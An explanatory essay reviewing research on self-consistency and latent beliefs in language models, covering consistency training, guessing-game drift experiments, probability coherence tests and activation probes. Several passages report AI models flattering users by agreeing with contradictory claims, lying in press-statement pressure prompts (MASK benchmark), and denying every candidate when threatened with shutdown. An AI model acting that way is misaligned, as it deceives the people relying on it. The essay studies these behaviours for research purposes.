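Most training scores each response separately. Pres, Li and colleagues argue that this causes failures that can't be seen in any single response (*Position: It's Time to Optimize for Self-Consistency*, ICML, 2026). Suppose one user asks, "MSG is safe, right?" and another asks, "MSG is harmful, right?" A model that agrees with both may get a good score each time, even though its answers conflict.

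They propose a function, φ, that scores related inputs and their outputs together. In its simplest form, φ is 0 if the outputs have the required relation and −1 if they don't. For paraphrases, the relation is sameness of meaning. For contradictory statements, the model should not endorse both. Training could then maximise:

ordinary training objective + λ × average φ

λ sets how much consistency counts. If 20% of the sampled pairs conflict and λ is 0.5, the penalty is 0.1. Another approach is to generate many answers, keep the consistent sets, and train the model on those.

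Pres and colleagues treat a wide range of problems in this way. If a model's answer changes to suit the user, equivalent questions get answers that are not equivalent. A model's description of itself should also match its behaviour, so a model whose output gives its accuracy on mathematics as 70% should be right 70% of the time. They acknowledge that checking this requires an outside source of correct answers.

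The main objection is that φ can't distinguish two true answers from two matching false ones. A model could remove the conflict about MSG by calling it harmful in both conversations. Take a yes-or-no question that a model answers correctly with probability *a*. The chance that two separate answers agree is:

*a*² + (1 − *a*)²

This is 0.68 when *a* is 0.8, and it rises to 1 as *a* approaches 1 or 0. Training that rewarded only agreement would tend to strengthen whichever answer was already more common, which would help on questions the model usually gets right and do harm where *a* is below 0.5.

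Comparing answers to related questions can help catch some false answers. If a false answer conflicts with five true ones that the model gives reliably, changing the false answer removes all five conflicts. But a false answer about an isolated fact, such as the year a clinic opened, may not conflict with anything else the model says.

Pres and colleagues discuss a similar problem in which a model avoids contradictions by giving overly cautious answers. They suggest combining consistency training with ordinary training that rewards helpful and specific responses. Ordinary training can also correct false answers, but only if its data or rewards favour the truth. They argue for consistency partly because easily available training data are running out, so the objection is strongest for facts that existing data cover poorly. Their proposal is therefore more convincing as an addition to training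 on correct answers than as a replacement for it. They also say models need not be perfectly consistent.

Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 on 100 facts it had previously got wrong, then trained a copy to keep giving the same answers when the prompt also contained related or irrelevant text. The copy's accuracy averaged 60.6% under pressure from misleading agents and sources, compared with 30.9% and 33.4% for two more conventional methods. But they point out that training a model to keep its answers could also make false ones harder to correct.

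### What agreement can show about belief

Matching answers have several possible explanations other than a belief. Before inferring a belief, researchers have to show that it explains the answers better than something simpler would.

| Explanation | How it produces matching answers | How researchers can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised phrase | Familiar words trigger the same continuation | Use new wording and ask about consequences |
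| Response bias | The model favours "yes", or the first option, whatever the question | Reverse the question and reorder the options |
| Low sampling randomness | The model always produces its most likely answer | Raise the temperature or examine the probabilities |
| Cue in the prompt | Every version of the question suggests the same answer | Remove the cue or suggest a different answer |

The questions about the clinic's beds illustrate the test for response bias. A model strongly biased toward answering "yes" would say both that the clinic has more than 50 beds and that it has 50 or fewer. If researchers asked only the first question, in ten different wordings, the answers would agree perfectly and the bias would go unnoticed.

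Passing these tests makes it more plausible that a model has a belief, but the case is stronger if related answers also change together. Suppose a model has learned that a clinic has 40 beds and answers a range of questions accordingly. If researchers edit the model to say 60, as Hase and colleagues did with other facts, it should also start to say that the clinic has more than 50 beds. Its answer about the opening year should stay the same. A model that had only memorised separate sentences would not change its answers this way.

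The supposed belief should also predict something beyond the answers already collected, such as whether the model would send 50 patients to the clinic. Otherwise, calling it a belief adds nothing to those answers. Some researchers also test whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other, or use statistical models to estimate a hidden belief from many answers.

A model that consistently treats the clinic as having 60 beds, and plans accordingly, could have a stable belief even if the number is wrong. Inconsistent answers also don't prove that a model has no belief. Random sampling can produce an occasional "60" from a model that strongly favours 40, and a model that gives in to unanimous opposition may be deferring to the group while its own estimate stays the same.

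## Experiments on a choice the model never writes down

Several groups of researchers have used guessing games to look for cases where a language model switches its choice, such as from an otter to a beaver, without contradicting its earlier answers. The model has to choose something and keep it out of the conversation, because if the choice appeared in the text, the game would only test whether the model can read.

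### Two kinds of inconsistency in one game

In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo and colleagues contrast implicit consistency, their name for latent consistency, with external consistency. Most earlier research tested external consistency, for example by checking whether a model contradicts itself in dialogue.

In their game, one model receives a list of ten candidates and has to secretly choose one. Another model asks yes-or-no questions to identify it. The candidates are either random numbers between 0 and 99 or named things, each with a list of attributes so that the first model doesn't need outside knowledge to answer.

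Suppose the list includes 21, 70 and 84, and the model has chosen 84. It correctly answers that the number is even and above 50. Luo and colleagues define two ways in which it could go wrong:

- **External inconsistency:** two answers in the same game, *a*ᵢ and *a*ⱼ, cannot both be true. In symbols, *a*ᵢ ∧ *a*ⱼ ⊨ ⊥, which means that the two together imply a contradiction. This would happen if the model also answered that the number is below 40.
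- **Implicit inconsistency:** at some turn *k*, the most probable candidate in the model's belief state, *b*ₖ, is no longer the original target *e*ₜ but another candidate *e*′, and both fit all the answers. If *f*(*q*, *e*) is the correct answer to question *q* about candidate *e*, then *f*(*q*ᵢ, *e*ₜ) = *f*(*q*ᵢ, *e*′) for every question *q*ᵢ before the final guess. A switch from 84 to 70 would meet this definition, because both are even numbers above 50.

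A belief state here is a set of ten probabilities, one for each candidate. Luo and colleagues estimate it by copying the conversation after every turn and asking a probe question in the copy: "What is the specific target's index you selected?" They number the candidates 0 to 9, so the answer is a single digit, and they read the probability the model gives each digit.

The *drift rate* is the number of times the answer to the probe question changes, divided by the number of turns. If it changes at 4 of 10 turns, the drift rate is 40%. Luo and colleagues also calculate the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the whole set of probabilities moves from one turn to the next. If *P*ₜ(*e*) is the probability of candidate *e* at turn *t*, then:

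KL divergence = Σ *P*ₜ(*e*) ln [*P*ₜ(*e*) / *P*ₜ₋₁(*e*)]

The divergence can be larger when the model's answer stays the same than when it changes. Suppose only 70 and 84 have any probability. If the probability of 84 falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the model's answer changes and the divergence is 0.08. The divergence is 0.41 if that probability rises from 0.55 to 0.95, even though the answer stays the same.

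To measure external consistency, a judge read the questions and answers of each game and reported any contradiction. The paper defines this score as the share of games *without* a violation, but its tables mark lower values as better, and its text describes a fall in one model's score as a reduction in violations. The scores below are therefore best read as the share of games *with* a contradiction. Under the written definition, GPT-4o would have contradicted itself in every game.

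### Frequent drift without contradictions

The table gives results as percentages. "Contradictions" means games in which the judge found at least one.

| Model | Numbers: drift rate | Numbers: contradictions | Named things: drift rate | Named things: contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.36 | 0 | 22.64 | 0 |
| Seed-1.6 | 17.37 | 42.86 | 11.31 | 0 |
| Seed-1.6 with reasoning | 28.57 | 0 | 11.05 | 4.88 |
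| DeepSeek V3.1 | 38.46 | 80.95 | 37.68 | 41.46 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 with reasoning | 54.25 | 28.57 | 27.01 | 7.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 0 | 12.25 | 2.86 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning | 71.15 | 0 | 33.42 | 2.44 |

GPT-4o's answer to the probe question changed at 43.36% of turns when the candidates were numbers, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's changed at every turn. Neither model contradicted itself in the conversations, so reading them would not have revealed these changes.

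Luo and colleagues set the temperature to 0 except for some reasoning models, including Claude's, that did not support it, so random sampling doesn't explain most of these changes. In the number game, reasoning reduced contradictions in the two models that had any but raised their drift rates. Luo and colleagues suggest that the models overthink a simple task, although Claude's drift rate in the same game fell with reasoning.

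The drift rate counts any change of candidate, so it is broader than implicit inconsistency, which requires both the old and the new candidate to fit every answer. If the model has answered that the number is above 50 and its probe answer then moves from 84 to 21, that counts as drift even though 21 conflicts with what the model wrote. Luo and colleagues also can't observe the original target, only the answer to the first probe question.

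The samples are also small. The published percentages are consistent with about 21 number games for most models, and the games are not independent, because they branch from shared openings. The gap between 0% and 43% is still far too wide to dismiss, but smaller differences between models may mean little.

### Training one kind of consistency without the other

Luo and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-14B on 1,009 number games with no contradictions. They used two training signals, cross-entropy and KL, separately and together. Cross-entropy, the usual signal in language-model training, rewards the model for reproducing the example responses to the probe question. The KL signal penalises the model when its probabilities at a later turn differ from those at the first probe.

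| Version of Qwen2.5-14B | Drift rate | Games with a contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.83% | 100% |
| Cross-entropy only | 31.63% | 14.29% |
| KL only | 13.99% | 100% |
| Both | 14.48% | 95.24% |

KL training alone more than halved the drift rate but left contradictions in every game. Cross-entropy training alone removed most of the contradictions but hardly changed the drift rate. Training Qwen with both gave results close to those of KL training alone, with a low drift rate and contradictions in almost every game.

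Together with the earlier results, these figures fill all four combinations of explicit and latent consistency, as measured by contradictions and drift.

| | Probe answer changes less often | Probe answer changes more often |
|---|---|---|
| **No contradictions** | Seed-1.6, named things (11% drift) | GPT-4o, numbers (43% drift) |
| **Contradictions in every game** | Qwen after KL training, numbers (14% drift) | Qwen before training, numbers (37% drift) |

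Seed-1.6 is only the nearest available case for the top left cell, because it changed its probe answer at least once in every game. The table still shows that neither measure can replace the other. A checker that reads the conversation would pass GPT-4o and fail both versions of Qwen, but the trained Qwen has a better drift rate than GPT-4o.

The bottom left cell also casts doubt on whether the answer to the probe question reveals the choice behind the model's yes-or-no replies. If it did, a steadier choice should have produced fewer contradictions, but the number did not fall. The KL signal rewards only a steady response to the probe question, so a model could satisfy it by naming the same index in every game and ignoring that index when answering the other questions. The training may therefore have stabilised only the reply to the probe question and left the rest of the game unchanged.

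### A test based on probabilities that must sum to 1

In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) look for an unwritten choice without asking the model to reveal it. They tell a model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 and insert a scripted reply confirming that it has done so. They then ask about a single number, such as "Is the number you're thinking of 7?" They test each of the ten numbers in 200 separate conversations.

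Suppose an honest person plays this game many times. She chooses 7 in 50% of the games, 3 in 30% and 8 in 20%. When asked about 7, she says yes only in the games where she chose 7, so her rate of yes answers is 0.5. For 3 and 8 the rates are 0.3 and 0.2, and for every other number the rate is 0. The rates add up to 1 because she chooses exactly one number in each game.

The same reasoning works for any pattern of choices. Let *P*(*x*) be the chance of choosing *x*. An honest player with a fixed choice says yes to number *i* only if *x* = *i*, so the chance of a yes is *P*(*i*), and:

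*P*(yes to 1) + *P*(yes to 2) + … + *P*(yes to 10) = *P*(1) + *P*(2) + … + *P*(10) = 1

The player must make the choice before hearing the question. If the question can influence the choice, the sum can take any value from 0 to 10.

Eleven of the 17 models that Huang and colleagues tested had sums below 0.05, because they said no to almost everything. For the version of GPT-4o released in August 2024, the rates were:

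| Number in the question | Rate of yes answers |
|---|---|
| 7 | 0.605 |
| 6 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.055 |
| 5 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.04 |
| 9 and 10 | 0.005 each |
| 1 and 2 | 0 each |

These add up to 1.085. With 200 conversations per number, sampling error in the sum is about 0.06, so the result is compatible with a true value of 1. GPT-4o therefore passes this version of the test.

A fixed choice requires a sum of 1, but a model that ignored the number and said yes at random 10% of the time would also score 1. Ten copies of a single conversation with that model might produce three yeses or none, whereas a player with one choice would say yes exactly once.

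GPT-4o's results for other ranges suggest that its sum of 1.085 was a coincidence. A player who keeps a choice would get a sum of 1 for every range, but GPT-4o's sum was 0 with two numbers, 2.18 with three, 1.6 with five, 2.025 with nine and 0.08 with 20. Huang and colleagues think the models estimate how likely a guess is to be right, which makes "no" the natural answer when there are many numbers.

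Failing the test also has more than one explanation. The derivation assumes the model answers honestly, but the instruction tells it not to reveal its number. A model could hold a stable choice and deny it to keep the secret, and the sum would then fall below 1.

### Contradictions that continue when the object is known

Huang and colleagues also ran a yes-no game with up to 250 questions. GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini had to think of an object and compare it with others by volume, length, weight, density or hardness. A game ended as soon as no object in the researchers' rankings fit all the answers, for example if the model said its object was both heavier than an elephant and lighter than a cat.

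GPT-4o mini contradicted itself in all 200 of its games, after 41 questions on average. GPT-4o reached question 250 without a contradiction in 13.5% of its games. Huang and colleagues argue that a person with an object in mind only has to compare two things at each turn, however long the game lasts. A model with no object in mind has to find an answer that fits the whole history, which becomes harder as the history grows.

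To test this explanation, they gave GPT-4o the missing information. In some games they told it at every step which object it had chosen, and in some they supplied the correct rankings.

| What GPT-4o received | Games without a contradiction |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 13.5% |
| The rankings | 3.0% |
| The object at every step | 21.0% |
| The object and the rankings | 27.5% |

Supplying the hidden object helped, most clearly when GPT-4o also had the rankings. Huang and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is keeping the object in mind. But GPT-4o still contradicted itself in 72.5% of games when it had the rankings and the researchers repeated the object at every step. Most of those failures must have a cause other than forgetting the object, such as wrong comparisons.

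Even if each answer had just an independent 0.5% chance of causing a contradiction, only about 29% of games would reach question 250. The yes-no game is therefore weak evidence about hidden choices, because the result also depends on whether the model can make 250 correct comparisons in a row.

In their last experiment, Huang and colleagues asked models to think of four numbers and rearrange them silently. The steps come from a magic trick in which the last number left always matches one set aside earlier. The best model that answered directly named matching numbers in 26% of trials. Among models that write out their reasoning first, o3-mini succeeded in 96.7% of trials and DeepSeek-R1 in 100%. The reasoning puts the four numbers into text, so the task no longer depends on unwritten memory.

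A model could succeed at this trick without following the steps, because any two matching numbers count as correct. For example, it could answer "7" to both questions, and two-thirds of o1-mini's correct answers did involve a 7.

### Hangman with and without private notes

When models do write a secret in their reasoning, they may lose it before the next turn. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, point out that standard chat interfaces discard the reasoning after each reply. In a brief trial in November 2025, they asked Gemini 3 to host Hangman. The summary of its reasoning showed it had chosen "galaxy". When the user guessed the letter A, the model reasoned from the word "jungle" and replied that there was no A. Both words have six letters, so the user would have seen no inconsistency.

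Baldelli and colleagues offer a proof that an agent with access only to the public conversation can't avoid this problem. Suppose the visible pattern is C, A and a blank, so the secret could be "cat" or "cap", and the user guesses T. The reply must be yes if the secret is "cat" and no if it is "cap". But the agent sees the same conversation in both cases, so it has the same chance of saying yes in each and can't be certain to answer correctly in both.

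This proof assumes that the secret could have been either word. An agent without private memory could still answer correctly by following a fixed rule, such as always playing "cat", because it could work out the word again at every turn. The same is true of any rule that always picks the same word from a given list of candidates. The proof therefore rules out remembering a choice that could have gone either way, but it doesn't rule out consistent play. Experiments are needed to show whether models find such a rule.

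Baldelli and colleagues tested four open models from 2025. After four turns of Hangman, they copied the conversation several times. In one copy, they asked the model to reveal its secret word. In each of five others, they asked whether the secret word was a particular candidate. The five candidates included the revealed word, and all were meant to fit the letters guessed so far. A model passed only if it said yes to the revealed word and no to the other four. In a second task, the model played a patient with a hidden illness, as it might for a medical student practising diagnosis.

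The table shows the percentage of games that each model passed, first for Hangman and then for the diagnosis task.

| What the model could read | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 2 / 2 | 12 / 26 | 4 / 12 | 12 / 14 |
| Mem0, which stores facts from the conversation | 2 / 2 | 6 / 50 | 4 / 20 | 8 / 18 |
| All its earlier reasoning | 94 / 66 | 82 / 54 | 94 / 16 | 98 / 82 |
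| Private notes, rewritten at every turn | 76 / 70 | 98 / 96 | 92 / 18 | 100 / 56 |

Models did much better at Hangman when they had a private working memory, a set of notes that the model reads before each reply and the user can't see. The notes usually contain fewer than 100 tokens, about a tenth of what it takes to keep all the earlier reasoning. Mem0, another memory system, mostly records what is said in the conversation. It stored the guessed letters and the rules of the game, but no secret word, because nobody had said one.

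Private notes help only if the model writes the secret in them. When Qwen3 32B could choose whether to update its notes, its Hangman score fell from 92% to 12%. In the diagnosis task, the same model tended to reveal its illness in the public conversation, which counts as a failure even if its answers stay consistent. That probably explains why private notes helped it so little there.

Shanahan and colleagues had anticipated the remedy in 2023, when they noted that a model could record its object in a monologue hidden from the user. The remedy also changes what the experiment measures, because the secret is now written down, though the user can't see it. A model that passes with private notes has shown that its answers can follow a written secret, which is explicit consistency.

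*Lying to Win* (Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues, 2026) used a similar arrangement to study deception. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 235B had to state their chosen object in a labelled field in every reply. The researchers then asked the models about each remaining candidate in separate copies of the conversation. Under ordinary instructions, no model denied all of the candidates, whereas models without a written choice often did so in the Hangman study. The contrast is only suggestive, because *Lying to Win* did not count games in which a model said yes to several objects.

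When the instructions threatened to shut the model down if it lost, Gemini denied every candidate in 26.72% of games and Qwen in 42.00%. A written choice therefore does not guarantee consistent answers, and a model may have a recoverable choice and still fail a test of this kind.

### Whether there was a choice to drift

Luo and colleagues treat the answer to the probe question as a sign of what the model believed before they asked. But that answer is another explicit output, and the text of the question can influence it. The word "drift" also suggests that the model had chosen a number and later changed it. If it never chose one, the drift rate measures how easily an improvised answer changes as the conversation grows.

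Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, makes this objection to Luo and colleagues. He uses the term "deferred commitment" for the mistake of treating a later report of a choice as evidence that the choice already existed. If a model plays 100 games with the same list of candidates and replies only "DONE" when told to choose, the text is identical in every game, so the model's internal state at that point is too. If it later names 3 in some games and 7 in others, the difference must have arisen when it produced the answer.

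Shkolnikov tested this on two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. He showed them ten options and told them to choose one secretly. In another condition, he added a sentence to the instructions: "Your secret choice for this game is index 8." He wrote the models' replies to the questions himself, so the conversation was the same in both conditions.

| | Told to choose secretly | Choice stated in the instructions |
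|---|---|---|
| Answers to the probe question | Spread across the ten options | About 99.9% of the probability on index 8 |
| Repeated probe questions | Answers changed, much as Luo and colleagues had found | Almost no changes |

The models could therefore keep a secret when the text contained one. They also followed their own choices once those were in the text. After Shkolnikov sampled an option from the models and added it to the conversation, they favoured it about 99% of the time.

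The models also gave reasons for choices that had come from sampling. When asked why they had chosen an option, they justified whichever option was now in the conversation. A model's explanation of why it chose a number is therefore no better evidence of an earlier choice than the number itself.

The script caused part of the drift in Shkolnikov's game. Two of the scripted answers narrowed the options from ten to one, so a model that had named another option had to change its answer to stay consistent with the conversation. Likewise, if a model in Luo and colleagues' game names 84 and then mistakenly replies that the number is below 50, its next probe answer should change to agree with that reply.

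The Hangman results are also evidence against the idea that the model has a single choice that changes over time. If it had one choice at a given moment, copies made at that moment should agree about it, but without private notes they rarely did. GPT-OSS 20B typically rejected every candidate, including the word it had just revealed in another copy. A bias towards "no", like the one Huang and colleagues found, may explain some of this. But the reason for supposing that a latent state exists is to explain the model's yes-or-no answers, and a choice that doesn't affect those answers would not explain them.

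Shkolnikov's argument rules out different secret choices in identical games, but all the games could still contain the same one. If a model always favoured 7, it would name 7 in every game, and the argument would not establish whether that preference was already there when the model replied "DONE". The two models he tested had no such favourite among the ten options, but a model might well have one for another list.

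Shkolnikov also doesn't claim that models have no hidden states. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used an activation probe to predict whether a model would call an external tool, in some cases before it had written any of its reasoning. This is evidence of a decision that precedes the text, but it concerns the model's next action rather than an unwritten choice that it has to maintain over many turns.

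For someone using a model to practise diagnosis, it makes little difference whether the model changed the hidden illness or never chose one. Either way, the symptoms may not fit any one patient, and the illness revealed at the end may not be the one an earlier answer implied. The difference matters for the study of belief, because a changing choice would be an unstable latent state, while an answer composed on the spot would be no evidence of a latent state. The experiments support the explanation that models that can read only the public conversation compose the answer on the spot.

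Most of the models in these studies date from 2024 and 2025. Shkolnikov's two are newer but fairly small, and none of the studies tests a leading model from 2026. A newer model could do better by applying a consistent rule to the list of candidates. A newer product could also do better simply by keeping its reasoning or private notes between turns. The product's answers alone would not reveal which of these had happened, and neither improvement would by itself show that the model had held a choice it never wrote down.

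## Estimating beliefs from patterns of answers and from internal activations

A model's answer to one probe question is weak evidence of a latent belief, because the model may have made up the answer when asked. For better evidence, some researchers collect many answers about the same case and test whether a single underlying estimate would explain them all. Others train activation probes to read such an estimate from the model's internal activations.

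### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder gave nine models 500 cases in each of three settings. In the first, the models read a patient's details and judged whether to test for chronic kidney disease. In the second, they read a transcript of a Werewolf game, in which one player secretly works against the others, and judged whether a particular player was the werewolf. In the third, they predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

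Each case came with 16 separate prompts. Three asked how likely the event was, as a number, a range or a point on a verbal scale. The other 13 asked for a decision. One was a plain yes-or-no choice, and the rest set four thresholds for acting, each in three forms. These are the three forms for a threshold of one third.

| Form | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Threshold | Act if the probability is above 33.3% |
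| Bet | You win two points if the event happens and lose one if it doesn't |
| Costs | Missing a real case is twice as bad as a false alarm |

Someone who only wants the best average result should act in the same cases under all three.

Smolin and Wilder then assigned each case a single number, *z*, between 0 and 1, which stands for the model's degree of belief that the event is real. If *P* is the chance that the model decides to act on a given prompt, then:

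ln[*P* / (1 − *P*)] = α + β ln[*z* / (1 − *z*)]

Each prompt has its own α and β. Because β must be positive, a stronger belief always makes the model more likely to act. β also sets how sharply the decision depends on the belief, and α and β together determine the belief at which the model is equally likely to act or not. A second equation relates *z* to the probability that the model states, which puts *z* on a probability scale.

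The test is meaningful only if the equations are this simple. Smolin and Wilder point out that one number could encode any set of 16 answers if the equations were flexible enough. They also tried using two numbers per case or a curved relationship, but neither improved the predictions noticeably.

To test the idea, Smolin and Wilder fitted the equations on some of the cases. For the remaining cases, they inferred *z* from some of a model's answers and predicted the others. In one version they used the three probability answers to predict the 13 decisions, and in another they did the reverse. They measured success by concordance, the share of pairs that the predictions rank in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5. Capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and weaker ones scored much lower. For the most capable models, the predictions remained accurate even for a form of instruction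 and a setting that were not used in the fitting.

For the best models, the stated probability alone achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of the full set of answers. Asking the model directly therefore worked well here, although it was an unreliable way to identify a secret choice in the guessing games. One likely reason is that every prompt contained the whole case, so the model could work out its estimate again each time. So *z* may summarise how a model responds to a patient's details without being an estimate that persists between conversations.

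Smolin and Wilder also asked who or what holds the belief. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write several passages of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each passage. About half of the variation in a model's probabilities for a case came from differences between the passages. In this sense, two copies of the same model can hold different beliefs because their contexts contain different text. This fits Geng and colleagues' finding that debate and reading change models' positions.

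### Incompatible answers from one belief

Suppose a model's degree of belief that a patient has kidney disease is 0.4. The model orders a test when told to do so if the probability of disease is above one third, but it declines a bet on the disease at two-to-one odds. These answers look incompatible, since the instruction and the bet imply the same threshold.

They can still come from a single belief if the model has a different turning point for bets. In this invented example, β is 4 for both prompts, but the turning point is one third when the prompt states the threshold and one half when it describes a bet.

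| Degree of belief | Chance of acting on the stated threshold | Chance of accepting the bet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6% | less than 1% |
| 0.4 | 76% | 16% |
| 0.6 | 99% | 84% |

Both columns rise with the belief, so an observer who knows the two turning points can infer the belief from either kind of answer. If the model had accepted bets mainly on the patients it considered healthy, no single number would have explained both sets of answers.

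Smolin and Wilder found such differences in weaker models, which often needed a stronger belief to accept a bet than to act on a stated threshold. The differences were largely absent in the strongest models. Reluctance to bet may also be reasonable caution about losing. But a model that declines a bet at 0.4 has failed to follow an instruction to maximise its points, even if the same belief underlies both decisions.

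### Probabilities that should add up

A model's estimates should also fit together. Suppose a newspaper reports that a clinic will close, and the model is unsure whether the paper is careful. In separate conversations, it gives these probabilities:

- The paper is careful (*z*, here a yes-or-no fact instead of a degree of belief): 0.3
- The clinic will close (*X*), if the paper is careful: 0.9
- The clinic will close, if the paper is careless: 0.2

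The law of total probability fixes the overall chance of closure:

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*z*) × *P*(*X* | *z*) + *P*(not *z*) × *P*(*X* | not *z*) = 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41

If the model answers 0.55 when asked directly whether the clinic will close, the two routes give results that differ by 0.14. This difference is called a residual.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, ran tests of this kind on seven models. The material included reports from sources with different track records, inspection logs for faulty machines, and invented versions of claims that combine several facts. The models had to infer the hidden fact from the records, which never stated it. Potash measured residuals in log-odds, ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)], which gives more weight to differences between probabilities near 0 or 1. The residual in the clinic example is 0.56 on that scale.

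A residual can arise because answers vary with the wording or because the underlying estimates conflict. To separate these causes, Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings and estimated how much of the residual did not depend on the wording.

| Model | Average residual | Persistent residual (95% interval) | Correlation of residual with error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 0.62 |
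| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.53 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.49 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) | 0.55 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | 0.40 |

The persistent residual gives large discrepancies more weight and covers fewer questions, so it can exceed the average. GLM and Gemini have the same average, but probably for different reasons. GLM's answers mostly scatter around a consistent set of estimates, so averaging several of them would help, whereas Gemini's estimates conflict however the question is worded.

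For the two most consistent models, the average residual is less than two percentage points. When the prompt gave every number, all seven models had small residuals on the track records and inspection logs, presumably because they could calculate the answer, so these results are better evidence of arithmetic than of belief. Even with every number given, some models had sizeable residuals when the claim combined several facts, averaging 0.38 for Haiku and 0.19 for DeepSeek. On such claims, every model's residuals were larger when the evidence was verbal, such as "most sources are careful", and Haiku's average rose to 0.80. Residuals were not reliably smaller or larger when one wording of a question led a model to reason for longer than another wording did.

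Large residuals also tended to accompany wrong answers. For every model, the average error was at least twice as high when the residual exceeded 0.5 as when it was 0.1 or less, although GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had few large residuals. Part of this link is unavoidable, as Potash notes, because the direct answer and the calculated one cannot both be close to the truth if they are far apart.

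The residual doesn't show which of the two to trust. When it was large, the calculated answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% for Haiku. A small residual doesn't prove accuracy, and neither do matching answers.

### Two readings of one probability

Tests like these assume that a model has one stated probability for each question. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, checked this assumption with the simpler rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 1. They asked Qwen3.8-27B whether a label, such as "entailment" for a pair of sentences, applied and whether it did not apply, and read the model's probabilities in two ways.

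The model's probabilities for a statement and its negation should sum to 1. When each was measured as the probability that the model's first word would be "yes", the sum was off by 0.293 on average. When the model wrote down its probabilities, the sum was off by 0.122 on average. The first-word method leaned towards "no" and rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs, while the written probabilities leaned slightly towards "yes".

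A researcher could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model's beliefs depending on the method. This matters for Luo and colleagues' guessing games, in which they estimated a belief from the probabilities of single digits.

Li and colleagues also tested Jev, a commercial model built to return probabilities for decisions. Its error was only 0.064. But the probabilities it gave to three mutually exclusive labels added up to 1.14 on average, so even a model designed for this purpose can assign too much probability to whichever label the question names.

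### Neutral answers and answers under pressure

Once researchers have estimated a belief, they can compare it with what the model says when it has a reason to mislead. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison on 1,500 items, each about a checkable fact, such as the American poverty rate in 2020. A pressure prompt gives the model an incentive to misstate the fact, for example in a press statement. The researchers also ask about the fact three times with neutral prompts, and add two indirect questions if it is a yes-or-no fact. If the neutral answers disagree, the researchers record the model as having no belief about the fact.

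The verdicts for a clinic that really has 40 beds would be as follows.

| Neutral answers | Answer under pressure | Belief | Verdict on the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 each time | 40 | accurate | honest |
| 40 each time | 60 | accurate | lie |
| 60 each time | 60 | inaccurate | honest |
| 60 each time | 40 | inaccurate | lie |
| 40, 50 and 60 | 60 | none | not counted as a lie |

The benchmark thus separates honesty from accuracy, and a true statement can count as a lie. Lying rates ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2, but these models date from early 2025 or before. Verdicts based on answers extracted by a judge matched those based on manual labels for 86.4% of 150 examples.

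Ren and colleagues avoided pressure prompts that offered new evidence, since a model might justifiably change its belief in response to them. They did not test separately for an intention to deceive, which they consider part of the situations. A model that writes a false press statement may be playing the role it was given, and some readers would not call that lying. The supposed belief is also an explicit answer, given without pressure. The reason to call it a belief is that the model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly and indirectly, which larger models did more often.

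### Contrast-consistent search

Activation probes can estimate a model's beliefs without relying on what it writes. Researchers usually train a probe by running many statements labelled true or false through the model, recording its activations and fitting a small classifier to them. But the labels limit such a probe to questions that people can already answer.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, replaced the labels with a rule of logic. Their method, contrast-consistent search, works as follows:

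1. Turn each question into a pair of statements, one that answers "yes" (*x*⁺) and one that answers "no" (*x*⁻).
2. Record the model's activations for both.
3. Subtract the average activation of all the "yes" statements from each "yes" statement, and do the same for the "no" statements. This removes most of the difference that comes merely from the words "yes" and "no".
4. Fit a probe that turns each set of activations into a probability that the statement is true, *p*(*x*⁺) or *p*(*x*⁻).

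The probe is fitted to minimise the sum of two terms, averaged over the questions:

consistency loss = [*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]²

confidence loss = [the smaller of *p*(*x*⁺) and *p*(*x*⁻)]²

The consistency term rewards probabilities that add up to 1. A probe that always gives 0.5 would satisfy it, so the confidence term rewards pushing one of the two probabilities towards 0. The confidence term is also not enough on its own, because a probe could satisfy it by labelling every statement false.

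| *p*(*x*⁺) | *p*(*x*⁻) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last two rows give opposite answers and have the same loss. The method sorts the answers into two groups but doesn't identify which group is true. When Burns and colleagues calculated accuracy, they used whichever assignment scored higher.

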